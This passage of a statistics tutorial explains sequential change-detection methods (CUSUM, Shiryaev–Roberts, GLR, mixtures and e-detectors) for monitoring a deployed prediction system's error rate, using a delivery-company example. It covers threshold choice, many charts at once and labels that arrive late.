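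Shiryaev (1963) took a Bayesian approach and gave the change point a probability distribution. If no change has happened yet, it comes at the next case with a fixed probability ρ. The task is then to balance the probability of an alarm before the change against the average delay after it. As Karunamuni and Zhang (1996), in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, summarise his solution, the best rule raises an alarm as soon as the probability that a change has already occurred, given the record, passes a fixed level. The odds of a change follow the recursion

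*O*ₜ = [(*O*ₜ₋₁ + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] × *f*₁(*x*ₜ)/*f*₀(*x*ₜ), with *O*₀ = 0.

When ρ is very small, *O*ₜ is approximately ρ times the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic *R*ₜ. In the eight deliveries worked through by hand, *R* ended at 54.6. If the company expects one change in 10,000 cases, the odds of a change are only 0.0055, even though half the predictions were wrong. Even at *R* = 1,000, the odds are 0.1, a probability of about 9%. An operator who expects changes to be this rare should want much stronger evidence before acting, but neither Lorden's criterion nor Pollak's depends on how rare the operator expects changes to be.

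### What makes the CUSUM optimal

Lorden proved that as γ grows, the smallest worst-case delay that any detector can achieve approaches

ln γ / KL,

and that a CUSUM with threshold ln γ achieves it. The proof assumes independent observations, with one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. Since the result is asymptotic, another detector could still be somewhat faster at any particular γ.

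Fifteen years later, Moustakides (1986) closed this gap in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. Under the same assumptions, if the CUSUM's threshold makes its ARL exactly γ, no detector with an ARL of at least γ has a smaller delay by Lorden's criterion, however small γ is. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes the quantity that the CUSUM minimises as the longest average delay, guaranteed regardless of how the observations behaved before the change.

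The theorem does not cover Pollak's criterion, under which the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure comes within a constant number of observations of the best possible delay, and that constant doesn't grow with γ. The theorem also doesn't help if the company has assumed the wrong error rates. The independence assumption is easier to relax. *Change, dependence, and discovery* reports that Lai extended Lorden's asymptotic result to dependent observations in 1998, provided that the average log-likelihood ratio converges to a positive constant and some further conditions hold. But the weight of each case must then depend on the earlier cases, so the company would need to know how one error affects the chance of the next.

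A detector might find changes faster than the CUSUM if it knew that they could occur only at certain times. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) shows that Lorden's criterion corresponds to complete ignorance about when the change may come. A company that worries only about its supplier's software updates, and knows their dates, could ignore all other starting points for a change. Chance clusters of errors between updates would then be less likely to cause a false alarm.

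### From a target to a threshold and a delay

Setting *h* = ln γ guarantees an ARL of at least γ. To show this for γ = 1,000, we can divide a sound system's record into rounds. Each round begins with the chart at zero and ends when the sum of the weights falls below zero or reaches *h*. The likelihood ratio starts each round at 1. An error multiplies it by 2 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 8/9, so the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, and the ratio's average stays at 1. A nonnegative quantity whose average stays at 1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000. With *h* = ln 1,000, each round therefore has at most that chance of ending in a false alarm, so the first false alarm takes at least 1,000 rounds on average. Each round lasts at least one case, so the ARL is at least 1,000 cases.

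Both steps of this argument, which Wang and Xie give in general form, use loose bounds. In the delivery example, a round lasts about three cases on average and roughly one round in 12,000 ends in a false alarm, so the actual ARL is about 37,000.

After the change, the sum rises by KL per case on average and has to climb by *h* = ln γ, so the detection delay is about ln γ / KL cases. The last column of the table assumes a chart whose weights match a rise to 30%, where the KL is 0.154 instead of 0.044.

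| Target γ | Threshold ln γ | Delay, error rate rises to 20% | Delay, error rate rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 156 cases | 45 cases |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 207 cases | 60 cases |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 259 cases | 75 cases |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 52 cases to the delay in detecting a doubled error rate, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ. The size of the change affects the delay much more. At γ = 1,000, a rise in the error rate to 20% causes about 16 extra wrong predictions before the alarm, while a rise to 30% causes only about 9 because the company detects it much sooner.

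These are first-order approximations, which keep only the part of the delay that grows with γ. They leave out the resets, which shorten the delay at γ = 1,000 from 156 cases to about 130, and the distance by which the last error carries the chart past the threshold, which lengthens it slightly. The slack in the guarantee affects the delay more. If the company used simulations to find the threshold that gives an ARL of exactly 1,000, the threshold would be about 3.4 instead of 6.9, and the delay would be about 60 cases. For an ARL of 10,000, the threshold would be about 5.6 and the delay about 110 cases. But the ARL would then depend on how accurate the simulated baseline is, with no slack to absorb an error.

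### Choosing γ from costs

A target of 1,000 is a round number, and nothing about the delivery business recommends it. The company can work out a better one from three quantities: the cost *A* of investigating a false alarm, the cost *c* per case of leaving a change undetected, and the average number of cases *M* between changes. If changes are rare compared with the delay, the average cost per case is approximately

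*A*/γ + *c* × ln γ / (*M* × KL).

The first term falls as γ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest target:

γ = *A* × *M* × KL / *c*.

Suppose an investigation costs €400 and a wrong prediction costs €20. Doubling the error rate adds one wrong prediction per ten cases, so *c* is €2. If the company expects one change in 10,000 cases, the formula gives γ ≈ 89,000. The next table shows the expected costs over 10,000 cases, using the first-order delays.

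| Target γ | Investigating false alarms | Undetected errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | €4,000 | €311 | €4,311 |
| 10,000 | €400 | €415 | €815 |
| 89,000 | €45 | €513 | €558 |
| 1,000,000 | €4 | €622 | €626 |

The company will not know these quantities precisely, least of all *M*, but rough estimates are enough. If its estimate of *M* is wrong by a factor of two, γ is wrong by the same factor, and the delay changes by only 16 cases. When in doubt, it should choose the larger γ, because a target eleven times too high adds €68 to the total, while one nine times too low adds €257.

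The γ in this calculation is the actual ARL, so the company could set the threshold by simulation at about 7.8 instead of 11.4 and have an ARL of 89,000 with a delay of about 160 cases. *A* should also account for more than the analyst's time, because analysts who learn that most alarms are false will begin to ignore them. If one change occurs in every 10,000 cases, ten of every eleven alarms are false with an ARL of 1,000, compared with about one in ten with an ARL of 89,000.

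Wang and Xie describe a different way to combine the two aims, which is to minimise −ARL + λ × delay for some weight λ. A detector that minimises this expression also has the smallest delay among all detectors with at least its ARL. The expression is an odd objective, though, because it gives equal weight to raising the ARL from 1,000 to 2,000 and raising it from 100,000 to 101,000. The first increase prevents five false alarms in 10,000 cases, while the second prevents almost none.

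### Fifty charts at once

Suppose the company keeps a separate chart for each of its fifty depots, and each chart receives one new case at every step. If the charts are independent and each has an actual ARL of 1,000, the company gets about one false alarm every 20 steps. When so many alarms are false, people start to ignore them, a problem called *alert fatigue*.

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. To bring the overall rate back to one false alarm per 1,000 steps, each chart needs an ARL of 50,000. This raises the threshold by ln 50, or 3.9, and increases each chart's first-order delay by about 88 cases, from 156 to 244. The added delay grows slowly with the number of charts, and with 500 of them it would be 140 cases.

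However, these thresholds depend heavily on a correct baseline. At a depot whose normal error rate is 12.6% instead of the assumed 10%, raising the threshold from 6.9 to 10.8 lengthens the ARL from about 2,200 cases to about 12,500, a sixfold improvement instead of the fiftyfold one the company expected. With many charts, a few baselines are probably wrong, and the depots with wrong baselines will produce most of the false alarms.

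A *pooled statistic* combines the evidence from all the charts. If a new version of the model doubles the error rate at every depot, the company can add up the fifty weights at each step and run a single CUSUM on the sum. The KL for the sum is 50 × 0.044, or 2.2 per step, so the CUSUM would detect the change in three or four steps. But if only one depot is affected, the sum falls by about 1.75 per step on average, because the weights at the other 49 are negative on average. It rises on average only when at least 23 depots have changed. Adding up fifty separate CUSUM values avoids this steady fall, since a CUSUM is never negative, but a change at one depot must still be distinguishable from chance fluctuations at the other 49. The company could reasonably run a pooled chart for faults in the shared model and separate charts for local ones.

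*False-discovery control* limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With fifty charts and a limit of 10%, it finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.10 × *i*/50, and raises alarms on the *i* charts with the smallest p-values. For a CUSUM at a time fixed in advance, *e*⁻ˢ is a valid p-value, by the same argument that guarantees the ARL. A chart that is high on its own therefore needs a value of at least 6.2 to raise an alarm, while five charts can raise alarms together if each is at 4.6 or above, which helps when several depots deteriorate at once.

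However, the guarantee covers only one review of the charts. If nothing has changed anywhere, every alarm is false, and the procedure keeps the chance of any alarm in that review at or below 10%. A company that repeats the procedure every day could still get a false alarm about every ten days, so it would need an additional limit on how often false alarms occur.

Ranking needs no threshold. The system sorts the streams by how unusual they look, and people work down the list for as long as they have time. *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues) describes such a system at Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group, which monitors American public-health data for outbreaks and reporting errors. The system handles up to 5 million data points a day. When the team rebuilt existing alert systems, those systems produced tens of thousands of alerts, and reviewers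 lost interest. Reviewers also couldn't tell from a day's alerts whether public health was calm or somebody had set the thresholds badly.

In a three-month evaluation of the ranking system, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as when they searched a dashboard by hand, and logged up to 49 in a session, compared with one or two previously. They had gone back to the dashboard after giving up on alerts, although the paper's abstract presents the 54-fold gain as an improvement on traditional alerts. The gain over an earlier prototype that already ranked the streams was fivefold. The evaluation involved three reviewers and introduced the changes one after another, so some of the gain may have come from practice. It measured how quickly people recorded events, not how long after an outbreak began they noticed it.

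Ranking fixes the amount of review work but doesn't limit the number of missed events. Joshi and colleagues report that reviewers never looked at far more events than they misjudged. A reviewer who finds several dull rows near the top may stop for the day before reaching a real outbreak further down the list. Public-health experts would rather check a false signal than overlook a true one. The delivery company could guard against such misses by ranking its fifty depots' charts for routine review and also investigating any chart that crosses a strict threshold, whatever its rank.

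## Detecting a change whose size or form is unknown

The delays and thresholds calculated above depend on the error rate being exactly 10% before the change and 20% after it, but the operator of an AI system seldom knows either rate. Wang and Xie assume for most of their tutorial that there are enough observations from before the change to estimate the baseline accurately. That may be true of a factory that has run for years, but an operator whose supplier replaces the model every few months has to estimate the baseline again each time from a few hundred test cases. The error rate also changes with the mix of inputs.

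The distribution after the change is even harder to know, because nobody can list all the faults a system may develop in advance. The three alterations that degraded Claude Code in 2026 had little in common, and each would have affected a monitored score differently. Many scores also don't follow a standard distribution. For example, if reviewers mark each answer between 0 and 1, the marks may not fit one before or after a change.

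### Letting the data choose the change

The oldest remedy is the *generalized likelihood ratio* (GLR), which replaces the unknown distribution after the change with whichever candidate fits best. For each possible starting point *k*, the company finds the error rate *p* that makes the cases since *k* most probable, then keeps the largest result over all starting points:

*G*ₜ = max over *k* and *p* of [ ln *f*ₚ(*x*ₖ)/*f*₀(*x*ₖ) + … + ln *f*ₚ(*x*ₜ)/*f*₀(*x*ₜ) ].

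The best-fitting rate is the share of errors since *k*, provided that share is above 10%. In the eight deliveries worked through earlier, the best starting point is again case 3. Four of the six cases from there on are errors, so *p* is 67% and *G* is 5.6. The CUSUM, which assumes a rate of 20%, was 2.5.

Part of that difference arises because the GLR uses the same cases to choose the rate and to measure the evidence for it. With a single case, an error gives a best-fitting rate of 100% and a likelihood ratio of 10, and a correct prediction gives a ratio of 1. For a sound system the average ratio is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, whereas the CUSUM's guarantee depended on an average of 1. Three errors in a row give a ratio of 1,000, whose natural logarithm just reaches the threshold of 6.9. A sound system makes three errors in a row about every 1,110 cases, so the GLR's ARL is at most 1,110,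 compared with 37,000 for the CUSUM at the same threshold. A company that uses the GLR has to find its threshold by simulation or from approximations, so it again needs an accurate baseline.

The GLR also takes a lot of computation. The best-fitting rate differs between starting points and shifts with every new case, so the GLR has no equivalent of Page's one-line update. After 10,000 deliveries, the company has 10,000 starting points to compare at each new case and has made about 50 million comparisons in total. Some scores allow shortcuts. For right-or-wrong predictions, the best starting point is always an error, which cuts the list to about 1,000, and Wang and Xie cite efficient algorithms for normal means and Poisson counts. But in general, the memory and work per case grow in proportion to the length of the record.

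A *window-limited* GLR stops this growth by using only the last *w* cases. According to Wang and Xie, it needs memory proportional to *w* and, in general, computation of at least the order of *w*² per case. The window has to be long enough for the evidence to build up, and smaller changes need longer windows. With a target ARL of 1,000, the first-order delay is 22 cases for a rise to 40%, 156 for a rise to 20% and about 3,300 for a rise to 12%. In a window of 200 cases, a rise to 12% contributes only 0.4 on average toward a threshold of 6.9. To choose the window, the company therefore needs a rough idea of the size of the change, which it adopted the GLR because it didn't have.

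### Averaging over possible changes

A *mixture* runs several charts side by side, each designed for a different change, and averages their likelihood ratios. Suppose the company runs four, for rises to 12%, 15%, 20% and 40%, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 100,000. Unlike the GLR's maximum, this average keeps the guarantee of the individual charts, so the ARL is at least 100,000. The alarm comes by the time any one ratio reaches 400,000, since a quarter of that is 100,000. On a log scale, using all four charts instead of only the right one therefore raises the threshold of 11.5 by at most ln 4, or 1.4.

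The table compares this mixture with single charts that have the same guaranteed ARL. The delays again come from Wald's approximations.

| True error rate after the change | Chart designed for 20% | Chart designed for the true rate | Mixture of four, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 40,000 cases | 5,000 | 5,700 |
| 15% | 1,160 | 860 | 970 |
| 20% | 240 | 240 | 270 |
| 40% | 55 | 34 | 38 |

The mixture is at most about 14% slower than the chart designed for the true rate, and it detects a rise to 12% about seven times as fast as the chart designed for 20%. This advantage depends on the strict threshold. At a threshold of 6.9, the chart designed for 20% would take about 3,100 cases to detect a rise to 12%, only slightly more than the 2,800 for a chart designed for 12%, because chance clusters of errors would set off either chart.

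If the rate changes to a value between two of the four, such as 27%, the chart for the nearest rate has to detect it. Shin and colleagues give an algorithm that spaces the charts over a chosen range. By their bound, covering every rate from 12% to 40% raises the effective threshold from 11.5 to at most 17, so the leading part of the delay grows by at most about half. With *K* charts, memory and work per case are proportional to *K*, however long the record becomes. If the company can't name a range, it can add charts for ever smaller changes as the record grows. The number of charts then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the record's length.

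A company can also estimate the new error rate as cases come in and use the estimate in the likelihood ratio. Shin and colleagues point out that this keeps the guarantee if the estimate for each case uses only earlier cases. The average ratio for a sound system is still 1, because the company chose the estimate before it saw the outcome.

### Building a detector from e-processes

Mixtures handle an unknown change, but each chart in a mixture still needs likelihood ratios, so the distribution before the change must be known. Shin and colleagues removed that requirement by replacing the likelihood ratio with an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the baseline holds. It is like the capital of a gambler who starts with €1 and bets against the baseline. If the baseline holds, no strategy for betting or stopping makes the expected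 capital exceed €1. A likelihood ratio is one example, but e-processes also exist when the baseline is a class of distributions, with no single distribution to put in the denominator.

An e-process tests whether the baseline has failed since the first case. To detect a change that could begin at any case, the gambler receives a fresh €1 before each case and bets it from then on, alongside the earlier stakes. Let Λₜ⁽ʲ⁾ be the value at case *t* of the stake that started at case *j*. The total capital is

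*M*ₜ = Λₜ⁽¹⁾ + Λₜ⁽²⁾ + … + Λₜ⁽ᵗ⁾.

After *t* cases the gambler has put in €*t*, so if the baseline holds, the expected capital should be no more than that. This is the defining property of an *e-detector*, a nonnegative running statistic that satisfies

E[*M*_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ and every distribution that the baseline allows. The sum has this property because the stake from case *j* counts only if monitoring is still going on at case *j*. The company knows whether it is before it sees that case, and from then on the stake has an expected value of at most 1. Adding up over all *j* gives at most P(τ ≥ 1) + P(τ ≥ 2) + …, which equals E[τ].

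The ARL guarantee follows in one line. Let *T* be the first case at which *M* reaches γ. If the average of *T* is infinite, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise an alarm is certain to come eventually, *M* is then at least γ, and

γ ≤ E[*M*_T] ≤ E[*T*].

The proof uses no likelihoods or approximations, and it holds for any γ. It also covers the average of several e-detectors, which satisfies the same inequality. The maximum of several e-detectors generally does not, and the GLR has a similar problem because it maximizes over possible post-change parameter values.

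If each stake is a likelihood ratio, the sum of the stakes is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. The CUSUM statistic is the largest stake, so it can't exceed the sum and is therefore also an e-detector.

### Scores between 0 and 1

Suppose the monitored score *X* always lies between 0 and 1, with high values meaning worse performance, and the company counts the system as sound as long as the expected score is at most *m*. Shin and colleagues multiply every stake by

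*L*ₜ = 1 + λ(*X*ₜ/*m* − 1),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the capital is at risk. A score above *m* raises the capital, and a score below *m* lowers it, but never below zero. If the expected score is at most *m*, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so each stake is an e-process. The whole detector is one line, starting from *M*₀ = 0:

*M*ₜ = *L*ₜ × (*M*ₜ₋₁ + 1), with an alarm at the first *t* for which *M*ₜ ≥ γ.

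For right-or-wrong predictions with *m* = 0.1 and λ = 1/9, an error multiplies the capital by 2 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 8/9, the same factors as in the Shiryaev–Roberts column of the earlier table. But the formula also works for a mark of 0.5, which multiplies the capital by 1.44, and the guarantee no longer depends on the error rate being exactly 10%. The best λ depends on the distribution after the change, so the company averages over several values.

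The guarantee requires that, while the system is sound, the expected score of the next case, *given everything observed so far*, never exceeds *m*. The observations need not be independent or share a distribution, and their spread can vary from case to case. For *m* = 0.1, an error rate that varies between 4% and 10% satisfies this condition, but one that averages 10% over the year may not. Suppose one day in ten is stormy, and the system errs on 55% of deliveries on stormy days and 5% on other days. The overall rate is 10%, but after a morning full of errors, the next prediction has about a 50% chance of being wrong, so the guarantee no longer applies.

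One way to restore the guarantee is to give the detector a single score per day, the share of that day's predictions that were wrong. If storms occur independently from day to day, the expected daily score is 10% whatever happened before, and the ARL is then measured in days. Setting *m* at 0.55 would also restore the guarantee, but almost no changes would then be detectable.

Shin and colleagues tried the method on a sequence that fits no simple model, the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no game is won or lost by more than 80 points, rescaled the margins to lie between 0 and 1, and took an average margin of at most −1 point as the baseline. With γ = 1,000 and a mixture of 190 charts, the sum raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, in the season when LeBron James returned to the team. The CUSUM version with the same threshold raised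 its alarm on 6 February 2016. The example shows that the method works without a model of the scores, although James's return was an obvious change.

### A limit on early false alarms

A large ARL can hide many early false alarms, as the coin-tossing detector showed. Ramdas proves that rules based on e-detectors can't fail in this way. If the baseline holds, they all obey the bound stated earlier for the CUSUM on the chance of an alarm within the first *t* observations:

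P(*T* ≤ *t*) ≤ *t*/γ.

The proof applies the definition to monitoring that stops at the alarm time *T* or at observation *t*, whichever comes first. If the alarm comes first, *M* is at least γ when monitoring stops, so E[*M*] at the stopping time is at least γ × P(*T* ≤ *t*). By definition, E[*M*] is also at most the expected stopping time, which can't exceed *t*. With γ = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 200 steps is at most 200/1,000, or 20%. An exponentially distributed run length with a mean of 1,000 would give 18%, so the bound is close to typical behaviour. The bound requires no independence beyond what the e-detector assumes, but it gives no information once *t* reaches γ, because it is then at least 100%.

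A stronger form of the bound allows the monitoring period to depend on the data:

P(*T* ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ]/γ for every stopping time σ.

This matters when people use the results so far to decide how long to monitor. Ramdas constructs a rule with γ = 10 that meets the fixed-time bound at every *t*. From the first observation, an observer can tell whether the alarm will come within five observations or only at the twentieth, each of which has probability one half. If the observer stops after five observations in the first case and after one in the second, the average is three, so the stronger bound would cap the chance of seeing a false alarm at 30%, but the actual chance is 50%.

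Ramdas's main theorem is that a rule satisfies this stronger bound exactly when it is equivalent to raising an alarm when some e-detector reaches the level γ. Any rule with that protection therefore uses an e-detector, even if it wasn't designed that way. The theorem doesn't help construct a good rule, though, because the e-detector in its proof is zero until the alarm and γ afterward, so it contains no information beyond the alarm itself.

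The protection makes it harder to detect a fault that is already present when monitoring begins. Ramdas compares charts for normally distributed scores with an ARL of 100. One chart has a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation, which violates the bound, and uses a stricter limit from then on. If the mean is already one standard deviation too high when monitoring begins, this chart signals at the first observation with probability 39%, while no rule based on an e-detector can exceed 9%. However, the chart's worst-case delay by Lorden's criterion is longer, at 11.5 observations compared with 10.8 for an ordinary Shewhart chart. An operator whose main worry is that a new model is faulty from its first day might reasonably prefer this chart.

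### The shortest possible delay

When the baseline is a whole class of distributions, the classical limit on the delay, ln γ / KL, needs a new denominator. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, use the smallest KL divergence between the distribution after the change and any distribution that the baseline allows, written KL_inf. They prove that no rule whose ARL is at least γ under every allowed baseline can have a delay, by Pollak's criterion, that grows more slowly than

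ln γ / KL_inf.

For scores between 0 and 1 whose baseline mean is at most *m*, they also construct a detector that reaches this limit for any distribution with a higher mean. So at least to first order, it performs as well as a detector designed for the actual distribution after the change.

Both results assume independent observations with one distribution before the change and one after it, and a KL_inf that is positive and finite. Both concern the limit as γ grows. The detector approaches the limit uniformly over all possible changes only if their means are at least a fixed distance above *m*. If the means can be arbitrarily close to *m*, how large γ has to be depends on the change.

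The formula can help the company choose a score. For right-or-wrong predictions whose error rate rises from 10% to 20%, KL_inf is 0.044, as before, and the first-order delay at γ = 1,000 is 156 cases. If the company instead grades its predictions, and the grades after the change are 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability, the mean is again 0.2, but KL_inf is 0.55 and the first-order delay is only 13 cases. A baseline with a mean of at most 0.1 could produce grades of 0.3 only if it also produced many near zero, and there are none near zero after the change. Grading predictions instead of marking them right or wrong could therefore shorten the delay far more than any refinement of the detector.

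### Changes that no detector can find

Some changes are undetectable under these guarantees, however long the company waits. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the exact condition for detectability. There must be a list of events, each concerning a finite block of observations, such that every possible distribution after the change makes at least one event on the list more probable than any allowed baseline does. The list may be infinite, but its entries must be countable. Some detector has a worst-case delay that grows no faster than a multiple of ln γ for each possible change if and only if such a list exists.

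An error rate passes this test because, if the baseline allows any rate up to 10%, the event "the next prediction is wrong" is more probable after any change to a higher rate. Lateness in minutes can fail it. Suppose the baseline allows any distribution of prediction errors with an average of at most zero, with no limit on how early a parcel can arrive, and that after a change parcels come 10 minutes late on average. Some allowed baseline is almost identical to the changed distribution, except for a tiny chance of a parcel so early that it pulls the average down to zero. That chance can be arbitrarily small, so no finite block of observations can separate the changed distribution from every allowed baseline. The company has to assume some limit, just as the basketball analysis assumed that no margin exceeds 80 points. It could cap the score at two hours early or late, for example, though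 it would then be monitoring the average of the capped score.

The theorem assumes independent observations with a common distribution on each side of the change. It also requires both the fixed-time bound on false alarms and an ARL target. With an ARL target alone, the equivalence no longer holds. The paper constructs a case in which the evidence for a change has no positive growth rate, yet a rule with an ARL between γ and γ + 2 has a worst-case delay of at most two observations.

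### Detecting a change without fixing a baseline

All the detectors above need a dividing line between normal and changed, such as a mean of at most 0.1. Sometimes the company only wants to know whether the error rate has moved up or down from its earlier level, whatever that was. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, handle this case by testing whether any single distribution could explain the whole record. For each candidate distribution, they start a new e-process testing it at every case and add up these e-processes. The detector's value is the smallest of these sums across the candidates, so it raises an alarm only when the sum for every candidate has reached γ. If nothing has changed, the true distribution is among the candidates, so the smallest sum can't exceed the true distribution's sum. The smallest sum is therefore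 an e-detector, with an ARL of at least γ and the same cap of *t*/γ on early false alarms.

Requiring a common baseline distribution is stricter than setting a ceiling on the mean. An error rate that drifts from 6% to 9% stays within a 10% ceiling but counts as a change under the common-baseline requirement. The paper's main results also assume independence, although an appendix covers dependent data and works through a two-state chain.

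The delay result requires stronger assumptions than the false-alarm guarantee. For scores whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Saha and Ramdas prove a first-order delay of 2σ² ln γ / (difference in means)². This is the same leading term as for a CUSUM designed with both means known. For a shift of 10 minutes with σ = 20, it comes to 55 cases at γ = 1,000. The change must also come late, because a system that was faulty from the first case looks exactly like a sound system with a worse baseline. The theorem therefore assumes that the number of cases before the change grows much faster than ln γ, while its logarithm stays small compared with ln γ. At γ = 1,000, where ln γ is 6.9, no number of cases comfortably satisfies both conditions. For example, 100 is large compared with 6.9, but its logarithm, 4.6, is not small compared with 6.9. The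 company could rely on the false-alarm guarantee at this γ, but it should check the delay by simulation.

### What the guarantees cost

Shin and colleagues compared their detectors with a CUSUM that knew the rate before the change, 0.5, and after it, 0.6. The observations were independent, and the CUSUM's threshold was simulated to give an ARL of exactly 500. Over 5,000 runs for each of six change points, its worst average delay was 91.3 observations. The GLR also had a simulated threshold but was given only a range of 0.51 to 0.99 for the new rate. Its worst average delay was 123.7, the largest of the four methods. The sum-based e-detector was given the same range and, instead of a simulated threshold, used 500, which the theory guarantees is high enough. Its worst average delay was between the other two, at most 36% longer than the CUSUM's. It was faster than the CUSUM for change points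 near 500, and in most settings it raised the fewest false alarms before the change.

The guaranteed threshold is less conservative here than the earlier results for the CUSUM might suggest, where a guaranteed threshold of 6.9 gave an actual ARL of 37,000 instead of 1,000. This is because the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic adds up the stakes, while the CUSUM keeps only the largest. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the expected value of the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic at the alarm equals the expected alarm time. The statistic is below 1,000 just before the alarm. The last step adds €1, and the error then at most doubles the total, so the statistic ends below 2,002. The ARL therefore lies between 1,000 and 2,002. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum over the CUSUM whenever the company can't simulate its threshold.

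The safety margin in the baseline adds a larger delay, which a single simulation with a correct baseline doesn't include. After a test on 500 deliveries, a cautious company would set *m* at 12.6%, the top of its confidence interval, instead of 10%. The divergence for a rise to 20% then falls from 0.044 to 0.022, and the first-order delay at γ = 1,000 rises from 156 to 319 cases.

The alternative, the CUSUM with a simulated threshold of 3.4, has no guarantee but a delay of only about 60 cases. Its ARL is 1,000 if the normal rate is 10%, but only about 300 if the normal rate is 12.6%. Estimating the normal rate from about 3,500 test cases instead of 500 shrinks the margin of error to one percentage point, and at a normal rate of 11% the ARL is still about 600. An operator can accept that kind of error if a false alarm takes up an hour of somebody's time.

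Shin and colleagues accept a simulated threshold when the distribution before the change is stable and known, or when there is a good sample from it. For an AI system, a good sample means several thousand scored cases from the same model version and similar inputs. If errors come in clusters, the simulation should replay whole days of the record instead of shuffling single cases, because shuffling would remove the clusters and make the ARL look longer than it is. The expected false alarms should also be frequent enough for the operator to notice if they come more often than the simulation predicted. With a target of one false alarm per 1,000 cases and 100 cases a day, the operator would notice within a few weeks.

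These conditions do not hold for a newly released model, for inputs that shift with the season, or for alarms that automatically take a system out of service. An e-detector takes longer to detect a change, but in these cases it protects against a mistake that the company would otherwise discover only through false alarms.

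## Monitoring prediction errors when correct answers come late or never

A chart of prediction errors can be updated only when someone learns whether a prediction was right. The delivery company knows within days whether a parcel arrived by the promised date. A bank that predicts loan defaults may wait years, and a hospital whose AI system summarises consultations may never learn that a summary left something out. Machine-learning researchers call the correct answer for a case its *label*.

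### Alarms only for harmful changes

Suppose first that the company learns every outcome on the same day. It may still not want an alarm for every change, since many changes do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore monitor the loss itself, which here is the error rate. From a labelled test set they compute an upper confidence bound *U* on the error rate before deployment. From the cases since deployment they compute a lower confidence bound *L*ₜ on the average error rate so far, valid at all times at once. The company chooses a tolerance ε, and the alarm comes at the first *t* for which

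*L*ₜ > *U* + ε.

The rule does not use the inputs, so a change in the inputs that leaves the error rate unchanged can cause an alarm only by chance. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/2, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. This guarantee holds even if the error rate drifts, as long as it stays below the limit, the cases are independent, and the loss has a known maximum.

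Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the rule on a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10%. They tested it on digits they had blurred, moved within the frame or covered with zigzag lines. Only the moved digits raised an alarm consistently, although to a person moving them is arguably the mildest of the three changes. In a second test, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the densest was consistently harmful. All these corruptions are visible, so a detector of changed inputs could have raised an alarm at any of them.

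Like any test on the whole record, the rule is slow to detect a failure that follows a long period of good performance. Suppose the delivery system's error rate rises from 10% to 20% after 1,000 cases, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The average error rate over all cases reaches 15% only after another 1,000 cases, and an alarm before then would count as false. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the usual remedy, which is to start a new test at every case. This turns the cap of δ on the probability of a false alarm into an average run length (ARL) of at least 1/δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to the same problem and shows that the delay is shorter when the rise in loss is larger.

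Machine-learning researchers had built simpler detectors for labelled streams well before this. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, tracks the error rate since monitoring began and signals a change when that rate plus its standard error exceeds the lowest level so far plus three standard errors. It too averages over the whole record, so it detects a change more slowly when the record is longer. Going by expected values, it would signal a doubled error rate after about 240 cases if the system had handled 1,000 before the change, and after about 640 if it had handled 10,000. ADWIN, from 2007, compares the older and newer parts of a window of recent results and drops the older part when the two differ too much. The Page–Hinkley test is a version of Page's cumulative sum that compares each score with the running average instead of a fixed baseline.

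### Waiting for the answers

When labels come late, the total wait is the detection delay plus the time the labels take to arrive. At 100 deliveries a day, the first-order delay of 156 cases is about a day and a half. If each outcome takes three days to arrive, the alarm comes about four and a half days after the change. A lender that learns of defaults after a year can't use them to detect a change in less than a year, whatever detector it uses.

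Late labels can also arrive in a misleading order. Suppose domestic parcels take two days and cross-border ones take ten. If the company expands abroad, almost all the results that arrive in the first days will be domestic, so the error rate will look normal even if the model predicts cross-border deliveries poorly. It is safer to enter cases in the order of their predictions, once nearly all the outcomes for a given day's predictions are known, but this delays detection until the slow parcels arrive.

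Sometimes a label costs money, for example because an employee has to phone the customer. If the company audits a random 10% of its deliveries, 156 audited cases correspond to about 1,560 predictions. For an audited fraction *a*, *r* predictions a day and *d* days until a label arrives, the wait in days is

156/(*a* × *r*) + *d*.

With *a* = 0.1, *r* = 100 and *d* = 3, this comes to about 19 days. A doubled error rate causes about 156 extra wrong predictions in the 1,560 cases, compared with 16 if the company checks every delivery. The audit has to be random, because checking only suspicious cases would measure the error rate among those cases rather than among all cases.

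Auditing also makes false alarms less frequent. An ARL of 1,000 audited cases corresponds to 10,000 predictions, or 100 days. If the company can accept a false alarm every 1,000 predictions, it needs an ARL of only 100 audited cases, which reduces the first-order delay from about 1,560 predictions to about 1,040.

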